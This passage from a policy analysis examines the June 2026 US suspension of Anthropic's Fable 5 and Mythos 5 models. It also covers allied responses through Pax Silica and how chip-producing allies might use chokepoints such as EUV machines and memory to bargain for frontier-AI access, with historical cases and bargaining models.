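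In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that Britain's AI capability was now the central question for national defence. British users were cut off even though Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

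Among Asian officials, Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates commented most directly. He said in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect American efforts to spread US technology. A week later he asked for trusted partners to be included in the process, so that countries could apply similar controls themselves instead of having them imposed. The governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan seem to have said little in public, although they had far more leverage.

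The suspension did little immediate damage. Fable had been available for only three days, few European public services depended on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do most of the same work. Cyber defence was the main exception, because defenders wanted the best available model to find flaws before attackers did. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

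A longer suspension would do much more harm once companies and governments had built such models into their daily work. When Washington held up deliveries of enriched uranium in the 1970s, a reactor could keep running for months on the fuel it already had, whereas a hosted model stops immediately when access is cut off. The best substitutes available in June were also American, so Washington could have restricted them too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

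Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were the obvious alternative outside American control. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected the order to make other countries somewhat more likely to choose them. A country that had promised to forgo frontier AI would face the same choice but could not build its own model instead.

### Why access returned

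Commerce first eased the order on 26 June, when it allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic offered officials earlier access to its future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

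Other pressures may have helped, though how much they influenced Commerce is unknown. The lawsuit challenged the order's legal basis, and critics warned that foreign competitors would gain while a leading American model was unavailable. AI Frontiers had predicted on 19 June that access would probably return, because the order also covered foreign researchers whom American laboratories needed to develop new models.

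No government appears to have linked the restoration of model access to chips or chipmaking machines. The published accounts of the settlement describe talks among Anthropic, its industry partners and US officials, and Lutnick's conditions concern only the company. The EU came closest to discussing the two subjects together. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that a European delegation was in Washington to plan a dialogue covering frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. But Commerce had already withdrawn the order, and there is no sign that the EU proposed trading concessions on chips for access to the models.

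Allied organisations also had to wait longer than American ones for Mythos. On 1 July the European Commission was still seeking access through Project Glasswing, and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. This delay is better evidence of how Washington ranks its allies than the original shutdown, which also affected Americans.

### What Pax Silica members promise and receive

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

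The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and mostly expresses shared beliefs. Signatories encourage partnerships in technologies including semiconductors, energy and "frontier foundation models". They say they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

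An ally could have cited that last clause in June. But the Declaration is not binding, and Britain, Japan and South Korea lost access to the models just as abruptly as countries that had never signed it. Asked about the restrictions at the June summit, a State Department representative said that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said that managing model releases carefully protected partners from attack. The same week, he called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

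Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities and help with buying American AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes this help as a "concierge" service, but notes that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia that sell the products. A pilot project called Pax Pass should speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, and Stanford University is involved in a training programme. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results so far. None of these benefits assures a member of access to a particular model.

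Taiwan has not signed the Declaration. In a joint statement on 27 January 2026, Taipei and Washington endorsed its principles and agreed to cooperate in close coordination with the signatories, Focus Taiwan reported. US officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Because the Declaration is not binding, staying outside it probably deprives Taiwan of recognition more than of any practical benefit.

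### Joining while the models were off

The two sets of events overlapped closely:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's models | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Not yet released | EU governments due to authorise the Commission to join |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | |
| 12 June | US order and shutdown | |
| 23–25 June | Both still off | The Netherlands and the Commission join |
| 25–26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 on 26 June | Summit in Washington |
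| 30 June | US order withdrawn | |

On one reading, the Dutch and the Commission gave up a chance to bargain. The Dutch signature was valuable to Washington because of ASML. Reuters called it "an important win" for American technology diplomacy in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*, carried by The Standard. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma signed during the same trip in which he lobbied against the MATCH Act and, in remarks carried by Euronext, warned of "cooperation by force". He does not appear to have tried delaying his signature until Washington promised access to frontier models or softened the bill.

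The timing of the EU's decision weakens this reading. Nine days before the American order, the member states were due to approve joining, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Some, including France, had held out for assurances, but these concerned their role in steering the EU's participation. The Commission would have had to reopen an agreement it had only just reached, over models that many people expected to be available again soon.

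Withholding a signature would also have put little pressure on Washington, which would have lost some publicity but no chips or machines. Withholding EUV machines would have been a far greater threat, but it would have worked too slowly to matter within 18 days, and the Dutch would have risked a serious confrontation over a commercial product that was only days old.

The other reading is that both judged cooperation worth more than a confrontation. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026), the Dutch government said it expected more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and help in keeping the country's leading role in chips. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. The Commission had proposed new laws on chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, so it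 was working with the United States while trying to reduce the EU's dependence on it. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

Governments would give reasons like these whatever their private motives. Still, the second reading fits the Commission's behaviour better, because it decided to join before the suspension. The Dutch case is less clear. Sjoerdsma could have delayed his country's signature for a few weeks with little downside, and the Netherlands got no visible concession for signing. But he probably gave up little, since Congress would decide the fate of the MATCH Act and the models returned within a week anyway.

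### The August letter and access since then

Washington soon also wanted its partners to stay out of a rival grouping. In July President Xi Jinping had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight models. By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement that they could not belong to both groups. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both.

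The draft described signing the Declaration as "a commitment". That is a lot to ask when the United States promises in the Declaration only to "endeavor" to share its technology. A country that complied would give up possible access to Chinese models without getting a firmer promise of American ones. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first.

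No ally appears to have obtained a guarantee of access to American frontier models by early December 2026. The Commission published a plan in July to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced AI, but it cannot bind the US government. Anthropic has called for a transparent process, set out in law, for government decisions on model releases. The Commerce Department has kept the power to withdraw access again.

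## Proposals to trade chip leverage for access to frontier AI

An ally that cannot count on access to American models could try to build its own. Washington might compensate it for not doing so if it had a realistic chance of succeeding. Otherwise, the ally would have to offer something else, such as its chips.

What an ally should ask for in return depends on whether it wants access to frontier AI or restraint in its development. An ally seeking access accepts that American companies will keep advancing and wants a secure right to use the results, while one seeking restraint wants everyone, including those companies, to slow down or stop. Most proposals so far concern access.

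### What an allied frontier model would cost

Days after the June 2026 suspension, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that a group of democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He thinks no single country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure to stop it. His main items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
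|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of American coding agents | 3 |

The largest item would buy about three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, at $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip. Together they would draw five to six gigawatts. Leicht assumes the project would need as much computing power as one major American lab has already scheduled. It would do more research than the lab but serve far fewer customers. He also assumes it would copy methods known to work, because treasuries would not risk money on a new kind of AI.

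Leicht says his numbers may be well off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. Some of them are not quite consistent. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying them his own range of $5 million to $8 million a year would cost less than $5 billion over four years.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone. The allied project would average $125 billion a year. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading because the American companies are building for billions of users. In an interview with Reed (2026) on 19 June, he said he expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the project's cost, which would put it near $600 billion by now.

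US opposition might be a bigger obstacle than money. The United States already has the legal powers to stop Nvidia from selling the chips. It could also cut off coding agents, the AI systems that write and run much of the software at frontier labs. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. He hopes the project could buy access to other agents for the first year or so, before Washington took it seriously, and then switch to its own.

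Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to protect the coalition's supply of chips. If Washington blocked the sales, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, and memory too if South Korea had joined. Nvidia needs those inputs and wants many customers, so it would presumably lobby for the sales to continue. This is a modest use of leverage because Washington would only have to leave existing trade alone, much as West Germany wanted it to leave the Brazilian contract alone. Leicht still calls it highly risky because the coalition would be using its best assets to protect one project.

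*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of a partnership of "bridge powers", citing Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Leicht doubts that any cabinet will approve the money.

### What a promise not to build is worth

If Leicht is right about the cost, no ally can build a frontier model alone. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that no state besides the United States and China can secure every layer of AI production, whatever it spends. One ally's promise not to try building a frontier model would therefore remove only a small risk for Washington, which could refuse to license the necessary chips anyway.

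A promise not to host other people's projects might be worth more. A state with spare electricity and land could attract a developer that wanted to escape regulation elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

Washington might also reward an ally for staying out of a coalition. Leicht expects it to offer large data-centre investments and exemptions from export controls to members willing to leave. These offers would in effect reward a country for not building frontier AI, but Washington would have no reason to make them until the coalition looked likely to succeed.

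The calculation changes if the aim is for everyone to restrain AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. By the draft's figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $500,000 in total, can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week. At that rate, about 1,600 chips, costing $50 million, could reach the limit in a week. Many allies could afford that. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

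Under such a treaty, an ally would be giving up something it could do. Its promise would also become more valuable each year, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by about two-thirds annually. Washington has little reason to offer an ally anything for staying out of a race it can't enter, but a worldwide halt would need the ally's cooperation.

### Supplying what the United States needs

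Leicht would prefer allies to make themselves useful to American AI. In an essay on bottlenecks, he argues that as intelligence becomes cheap, whatever AI cannot supply becomes more valuable. His examples include lithography, robots, industrial data and factories that can quickly make what AI designs. If AI multiplies what an economy can produce, the United States gains more from AI when its allies have more industry.

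In return, he suggests, allies could negotiate for access to models, a supply of computing power and protection by AI-based defences. He urges them to start early because he expects the terms to worsen as AI becomes more important. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* also favours integration, since full self-sufficiency might make a country more resilient but would limit its influence.

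Critics think this would deepen allies' dependence. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls a later version of Leicht's plan "a recipe for further capture" by American labs. Leicht accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that the United States would still have more leverage than its allies and would have a reason to rebuild its own industry and cut them out.

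In *The Moonshot*, Leicht objects even more strongly that no interdependence truly binds an administration as volatile as the current one, though he still thinks integration is the best bet. Taiwan is already trying something similar by presenting itself as an indispensable partner, and its chips have so far brought it tariff relief but no defence commitment.

### Pooling the chokepoints

In *The Future's Not Set*, newsletter writer guywj makes a more confrontational proposal. guywj accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage, and so proposes that allies combine their chokepoints and negotiate together for access to American frontier models. If that failed, the coalition could build its own models.

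The idea draws on an article in *The Economist* by Judith Dada, who also worked on *Europe 2031*, a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues in which Europe ends up economically and politically sidelined. According to guywj, Dada's list consists of Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers other than Britain increasingly see a need to cooperate, and it calls for Britain to help.

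Pooling would help with two of Dylan's three conditions for leverage. The United States could pay Micron to expand its memory production, but it could not replace ASML and Japan's chemical companies at the same time. A pool could also do damage sooner and for longer than any member could alone, because it would combine the quick effect of a memory cut-off with the lasting effect of an EUV cut-off.

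The third condition, withstanding escalation, is still the hardest to meet. Washington would only have to persuade one or two members to leave the pool. The more dangerous the pool became, the more Washington would offer the first member to leave, and the less leverage the remaining members would have. Leicht thinks Britain is an especially likely target for such an offer. The Dutch preferred to negotiate alone over ASML even when they could have gone through the EU.

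The members would also differ in how much protection they need. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a coalition against American wishes, partly because of their security needs. Without South Korea and Japan, the coalition could not threaten to cut off memory and photoresist, the threats that would take effect fastest. Taiwan is neither on Dada's list, as guywj reports it, nor among the members Leicht considers, so neither coalition would include TSMC.

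The United States could retaliate against each member where it is most vulnerable. In the interview with Reed, Leicht mentions tariffs on unrelated goods, reduced intelligence sharing and less help for Ukraine, and concedes that no clever AI policy can solve this problem. To prevent defection, he proposes that members commit money, staff and infrastructure in advance so that they can't take them back. That could work for a joint laboratory, but a government can't hand over its power to license exports as easily.

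Governments also might not control everything they put into the pool. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts nine positions in the AI supply chain linked to Swiss companies but only one on Swiss territory, and notes that hosting a headquarters or a factory does not prove government control.

guywj replies that side deals would threaten a joint frontier model just as much, and that pooling would be a far cheaper way to find out whether the coalition can hold. It would not be free, though. A failed threat would still encourage American companies to pay for other suppliers, as Japan's restrictions encouraged South Korea to do in 2019. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, warns that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints. Pooling seems most likely to work for a limited, defensive demand, such as asking Washington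 not to cut off something its allies already buy.

### Two designs for an agreement

Belfield's September 2024 plan would use the allies' control of chips to enforce rules on other states. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, and an international agency would check that they did so. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling would not help an excluded state for long, because newer chips would soon outperform its stock.

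Only five producers would need to participate actively in the agreement: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in chip production have one to three manufacturers, whereas each type of dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59. Belfield expects the allies to take part because they worry about dangerous AI and value their ties with Washington. But if the agreement could not work without them, they could also set terms before joining.

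The plan also includes a joint frontier project led by the United States, to which allies would contribute money, chips, talent and energy. If Washington excluded them, they could withhold these resources and start a rival project. Belfield thinks this might give them some leverage, but calls it very much a second-best option. He doubts that Britain or France would replace American protection of East Asia if Washington withdrew it in response.

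MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is designed to restrain everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that could later admit others, such as states with "specific leverage over AI development." The Netherlands and South Korea would have a good claim to seats. A seat would be very valuable because the council acts by consensus and any member can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. For the same reason, Washington and Beijing would probably want to keep the council small.

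Members outside the council would have much less influence. The council could invite them to its discussions, and they could recommend amendments, but amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them. Taiwan would find it especially hard to get a seat with China already on the council. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without signing, as it has done with the NPT, and accept inspections.

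The rules on withdrawal are harsh for countries with chip industries. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, give up or disable its large AI clusters and other assets that could help build superintelligence, including advanced chipmaking equipment. South Korea could lose the factories that gave it leverage. An ally would therefore have to secure its terms before joining. Belgium failed to do this in 1944, when it committed its uranium before anyone had defined what it would receive.

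### Model access and computing capacity

Assured model access is the most common demand. guywj's coalition would negotiate for it, and Chatham House recommends partnerships in which countries give AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing infrastructure. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes a possible deal in which a government signs a framework agreement with several developers that covers its own use and sets conditions for contracts with private companies.

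He identifies three ways the supply could fail. The developer could raise prices or offer a weaker model, ration access when computing power was short, or cut the country off altogether. A cut-off would be obvious within minutes, but rationing would be harder to prove because the developer could blame a genuine shortage. An ally might not know it was getting second-best models if the strongest ones were available only inside the lab or to the US government.

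Withholding chips would be a poor response to most of these breaches. The ally would lose access at once, while a halt in EUV exports could take years to hurt the developer. Withholding memory chips would hurt it sooner, but stopping deliveries over a disputed slowdown would be drastic. Leicht recommends using several suppliers and keeping a weaker domestic or European model as a fallback. For the joint project, Belfield suggests transferring a model's weights to a licensed organisation in each member country. That would make it much harder to cut off access remotely, though the United States would worry more about theft.

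Computing capacity is a more practical demand, and might mean a reserved share of Nvidia's production or an American-financed data centre on the ally's territory. Reed lists "compute-for-access deals" as part of Leicht's preferred strategy, in which a country would host data centres in exchange for access to models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that labs might want capacity abroad to reduce their political risk in the United States, provided a big data centre took 18 to 24 months to build rather than four years.

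An ally can improve its offer without threatening anyone if it can get data centres running sooner. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how soon a data centre starts running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American centre more than $500 million over its life.

The ally could easily notice a breach by counting the chips that arrived. Withholding machines or memory would also be a more proportionate response than in a dispute over model access, because both sides would be delaying hardware deliveries. Chips already in the country would keep working unless they contained a remote lock. Belfield describes a design for a chip that slows or stops unless it regularly receives digital approval from another party. An ally that accepted such chips would be almost as exposed as one that rented a model, so it should insist on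 sharing control of the lock.

### A share of the revenue

No detailed proposal for giving allies a share of American AI revenue seems to exist. The closest is Belfield's proposal for a joint project whose members would share the benefits of the models. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's financial contribution affected its access to technology and its chance to bid for work. Leicht's project would give governments shares in the new lab, but that would be a return on their own investment.

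An ally would find it difficult to check whether it had received a promised share. It would need the right to audit American companies, which could move profits between subsidiaries or dispute which revenue came from AI. A vague promise would be worth even less, as Belgium found when it asked for its "equitable" part in atomic energy.

Chip producers could get a share more simply by charging more. Dylan thinks ASML could raise its margins considerably, and memory makers are already earning record profits. Their governments could tax those profits, roughly as Belgium tried to with the Congo's uranium. This would require no promise from Washington and no threat to stop deliveries, though large price rises would attract new suppliers and perhaps American tariffs.

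### Votes and inspections

A vote on development matters most to an ally that wants restraint, because an ally that only wants access has little reason to vote on training runs whose results it hopes to use. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by simple majority and by votes weighted according to funding, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three because it could be blocked or outvoted. The United States would more likely consult allies, who could choose to leave. In MIRI's draft, a council seat would give an ally a veto, including over changes to the training limits.

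The most likely serious breach would be a secret training run. Withholding supply would come too late to stop it, because the developer would already have the chips it needed. Belfield describes multiparty control, in which the chips would start a large run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. This would let a government enforce a vote without stopping exports, but engineers would first have to build it into new chips and make it hard to remove.

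An ally would learn of such a run through inspections. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval, on site, for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Other members could raise concerns and request inspections, but the council would decide whether to approve those requests. An ally might reasonably ask for its own inspectors to be present, particularly if its companies had supplied the hardware.

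Chip-producing allies could also check the American and Chinese declarations more independently than any ordinary member could. The draft relies on sales records to find chips that owners have not declared, and TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung know roughly how much they have shipped. Their governments could compare those figures with the inspectors' counts.

Withholding supply also suits this demand better than the others. If a government closed a data centre to inspectors, the allies could stop deliveries of new chips and memory until the government let inspectors back in. The NPT similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material without inspections. The rule would be hard to apply to the United States, which could retaliate against any ally that tried.

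### Security commitments

An ally could also ask for protection. Leicht suggests that countries with valuable industries might persuade Washington to extend its "security umbrella" to cover AI-based defences. In MIRI's draft, security is one of the benefits that could encourage states to join a worldwide halt. An ally bargaining for access would want help against attackers with advanced AI, while one that had agreed to a halt would want protection from a country that broke the agreement.

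Some US breaches would be visible, such as a troop withdrawal or a delay in sharing a defensive AI model. But an ally would find out only in a crisis whether the United States would fight for it. Withholding memory chips or chipmaking machines at that point would do little to change the outcome and could weaken the US forces the ally was asking for help.

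## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No government has yet tried to trade its chips for access to American AI models. The best guide to how Washington might respond is how it has treated allies that had other things to trade:

| Case | What the ally held | Time needed to replace it | US countermeasure | What the ally asked for | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | A possible bomb | Not replaceable | Threat to reactor loans; pressure on France and Canada | Details of nuclear help before it cancelled | Loans it already expected; a promise on troops |
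| Taiwan, 1976–88 | A possible bomb | Not replaceable | Repeated pressure; a CIA informant | To keep US arms and fuel | Both, but it lost its defence treaty |
| Belgium, 1944–60 | Most of the uranium for the first US bombs | About ten years | New mines elsewhere | A share in atomic energy; later, more money | Research funds, tax revenue, early reactor technology |
| West Germany, 1975–77 | Fuel plants Brazil wanted | Another seller might have stepped in | Diplomatic pressure; an offer of fuel to Brazil | To keep its contract | It kept the contract |
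| France, 1976–78 | A fuel plant Pakistan wanted | Few other sellers | Diplomatic pressure | To keep its contract, then US help in ending it | No known payment |
| Netherlands, 2018–24 | EUV and DUV machines | No substitute for EUV in sight | Lobbying, then the zero threshold | Narrow controls and time to adapt | Both, until Washington widened its rules |
| Netherlands, 2026 | EUV and DUV machines | No substitute for EUV in sight | The MATCH Act | An end to the bill | No visible concession by 4 December |
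| Taiwan, 2025–26 | Most of the world's advanced chips | Into the 2030s | Tariffs; plants in Arizona | Lower tariffs and chip exemptions | A 15% rate and duty-free quotas |
| South Korea, 2025–26 | About four-fifths of HBM | Several years | Tariffs; yearly licences for plants in China | Lower tariffs, submarines, enrichment | A 15% rate, submarine approval, support for enrichment talks |

The allies whose assets were hardest to replace did not get the best results. West Germany kept the contract it wanted even though it had nothing the United States needed to buy, while the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, got a short list of restrictions and some extra time.

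Most of these allies asked Washington to leave something alone or to lift a burden it had created. Belgium in the 1940s and South Korea in 2025 asked for more and gave a lot in return. Belgium committed its ore, and South Korea promised $350 billion.

Nine cases make a small sample, and the last column probably overstates the allies' leverage, because Washington had other reasons for some of what it gave. The suspension of two frontier models in June 2026 is not in the table because no ally appears to have offered or threatened anything to get them back.

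### A simple bargaining model

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two sides would divide the benefits of a deal. In its simplest form, where one side can pay the other in money, they split the gain from agreement equally, above what each would get without it. The model uses three terms:

- A side's **payoff** is how much better or worse off it ends up than it is today.
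- The **disagreement point** is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if talks fail.
- The **gain from agreement** is their combined payoff with a deal, minus their combined payoff at the disagreement point.

The ally ends up with *d*<sub>A</sub> + (*V* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>U</sub>)/2, where *V* is the combined payoff with a deal, and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>U</sub> are the payoffs of the ally and the United States without one.

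Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington wants an ally to forgo frontier AI. The ally's promise is worth $60 billion a year to the United States and costs the ally $20 billion a year. A deal would leave the two countries $40 billion a year better off in total, whatever Washington pays for it.

If talks fail, the ally can give way or, if it has a chokepoint, cut off supply. If it gives way, Washington denies it advanced processors and gets what it wanted without giving anything in return. The ally still loses 20, and the United States gains 52 instead of 60 because of the quarrel and some lost chip sales.

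A client with no chokepoint can only concede. A deal raises the two sides' combined payoff from 32 to 40, and each side gets half of the gain, or 4. Washington gives the client 4 in return for a promise that lowers the client's payoff by 20.

If a cut-off would make the United States lose 40 and the ally only 10, the ally's threat is credible, because it would lose 20 by granting the request without payment. Without a deal, their combined payoff is −50, and agreement would raise it by 90. Splitting that gain equally gives the ally 45, which raises its payoff from −10 to 35. Since the ally gives up something worth 20, it needs a payment of 55 to reach 35. The United States still comes out 5 ahead, so it would rather pay than drop its request.

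The last ally could do the same damage to the United States, but it would lose 50 from a cut-off once Washington retaliated. It would lose only 20 by giving way, so it gives way, and because Washington knows this, the ally gains nothing extra from its chokepoint.

| | Client | Holder with a credible threat | Holder for whom a cut-off costs more than giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| If talks fail | Gives way | Cuts off supply | Gives way |
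| Ally's payoff without a deal | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| US payoff without a deal | 52 | −40 | 52 |
| Gain from agreement | 8 | 90 | 8 |
| US payment | 4 | 55 | 4 |
| US payment once half the supply is replaced | 4 | 45 | 4 |

The bottom row assumes that the United States replaces half the supply over five years and that the damage from a cut-off falls in proportion, from 40 to 20. The payment to the credible holder then drops by 2 a year. It could also drop suddenly, because a less dependent United States could retaliate harder. If that raised the ally's cost from 10 to more than 20, the threat would stop being credible and the payment would fall to 4.

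The model helps explain why West Germany succeeded. It threatened only to go ahead with the sale, which hurt it less than cancelling would have. The Netherlands looks more like the ally in the right-hand column. *Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues, 2026) defines leverage as the capacity to impose costs without incurring proportionate harm, and by that definition the ally in that column has no leverage.

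Washington can also move an ally into the right-hand column by combining threats. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that American power comes from coordinating threats across unrelated relationships. An ally that defies Washington over chips might lose access to dollar finance as well as American parts. The ally usually has only one or two good threats of its own.

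### Why nearly all is much more than most

The bottom row of the example probably overstates the ally's leverage, because the damage from a cut-off falls faster than the ally's share of supply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, explain that a country controlling 95% of an input has far more power than one controlling 85%, because at 85% the other suppliers are large enough to give the target a real alternative.

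Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for this. When a supplier that controls a share *s* of an imported input withdraws, the effective price of that input rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>1/(σ − 1)</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch between countries' versions of the input. The economists use 6 for ordinary goods and about 1.8 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The table uses 2 for the difficult case to keep the arithmetic simple.

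| Share controlled | Price factor if switching is fairly easy (σ = 6) | Price factor if switching is hard (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 100 |

When switching is hard, increasing control from 85% to 95% triples the price, and a further increase to 99% multiplies it by five. At 100%, the formula gives no finite price.

In a simplified version of the same model, the target's loss is proportional to the logarithm of the price factor. Suppose the credible holder in the example started with 95% of the supply. Replacing half of that would leave it with 47.5% and cut the damage to the United States from 40 to about 9, rather than halving it to 20. The payment would fall from 55 to about 39, and nearly half of that fall would come in the first year. Washington therefore gains most from the first small alternative supplier, and an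 ally that waits a year or two to see how negotiations develop may lose much of its leverage.

The formula helps explain why EUV machines are a stronger chokepoint than HBM. ASML controls its entire market, while Micron's 18% share leaves South Korea below the 85% line. The formula also suggests caution about long lists of European strengths. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Relearning the language of power* counts 67 products, including EUV machines, for which Europe supplies more than 80% of US imports. At 80%, an alternative supplier already exists, and import shares exclude US domestic production.

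A large market share isn't enough to create a chokepoint. According to Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, a true chokepoint must have no short-term substitute, and using it must do its holder little harm. In early 2020 China supplied about three-quarters of American medical masks, and shortages followed when it restricted exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. By contrast, a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to start producing.

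This research is hard to apply to allies because it is about great powers pressuring smaller economies, while the allies would be pressuring the United States, a large economy with many suppliers of its own. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which models world trade, attributes nearly all of the relation between size and power to the same lost trade being a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The smaller country is still more powerful in nearly a quarter of pairs where neither economy is more than twice the other's size, but no chip-producing ally has an economy close to half the size of the US economy.

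The formula also describes the medium run, after buyers have had time to adjust their purchases, so it may understate the harm from a sudden halt in HBM supply. Micron, with an 18% share, could not quickly supply everyone.

A more important difference from the Nash model is who gets the gain. Clayton and colleagues assume that the great power makes a final offer that leaves the other side no better off than if it had refused. With the figures above, Washington would pay the client nothing and the credible holder only 10, just enough to make the promise no worse for it than a cut-off. The damage a cut-off would do to the United States would not affect the price, so the ally would gain nothing from becoming more indispensable unless it also became better able to withstand a cut-off.

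The historical results look closer to the final offer than to an equal split, because most allies got little more than the minimum they would accept. But the Nash model also predicts that allies get little when threats aren't credible, so we can't really tell from these cases which assumption is right.

### How a chip cut-off differs from a bomb programme

If South Korea had carried out its threat to build a bomb in the 1970s, it might have lost American protection, but the bomb would have partly replaced it. If the Netherlands carried out a threat to stop EUV exports, it would be left with machines it hadn't sold. An ally has a better reason to follow through when it can use what it threatens to make, so the chip threat is less believable than the nuclear one, even though stopping exports could do more direct damage to the American economy.

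The damage would also differ. Washington feared that a South Korean or Taiwanese bomb would spread nuclear weapons and alarm the neighbours. A chip cut-off would slow down the United States itself, including in its competition with China, a country that Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have their own reasons to worry about. Belgium faced a milder version of this problem, because its uranium went into the arsenal that defended it.

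Chips are a better bargaining asset than a nuclear programme in one respect. South Korea gave up most of its leverage when it cancelled its reprocessing plant, and it could not easily restart the programme if Washington broke its word. Buyers need new deliveries of memory chips and chipmaking machines every year, and the machines need servicing. An ally could therefore accept benefits in instalments and stop deliveries if the benefits didn't arrive.

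Washington would have the same opportunity. American models also have to be supplied continuously, and a government can cut off a hosted model within hours. Washington might reopen the price as its alternatives grew. In the example, an ally with a long contract at 55 would, after five years, face a buyer who knew that the threat was worth 45 or less.

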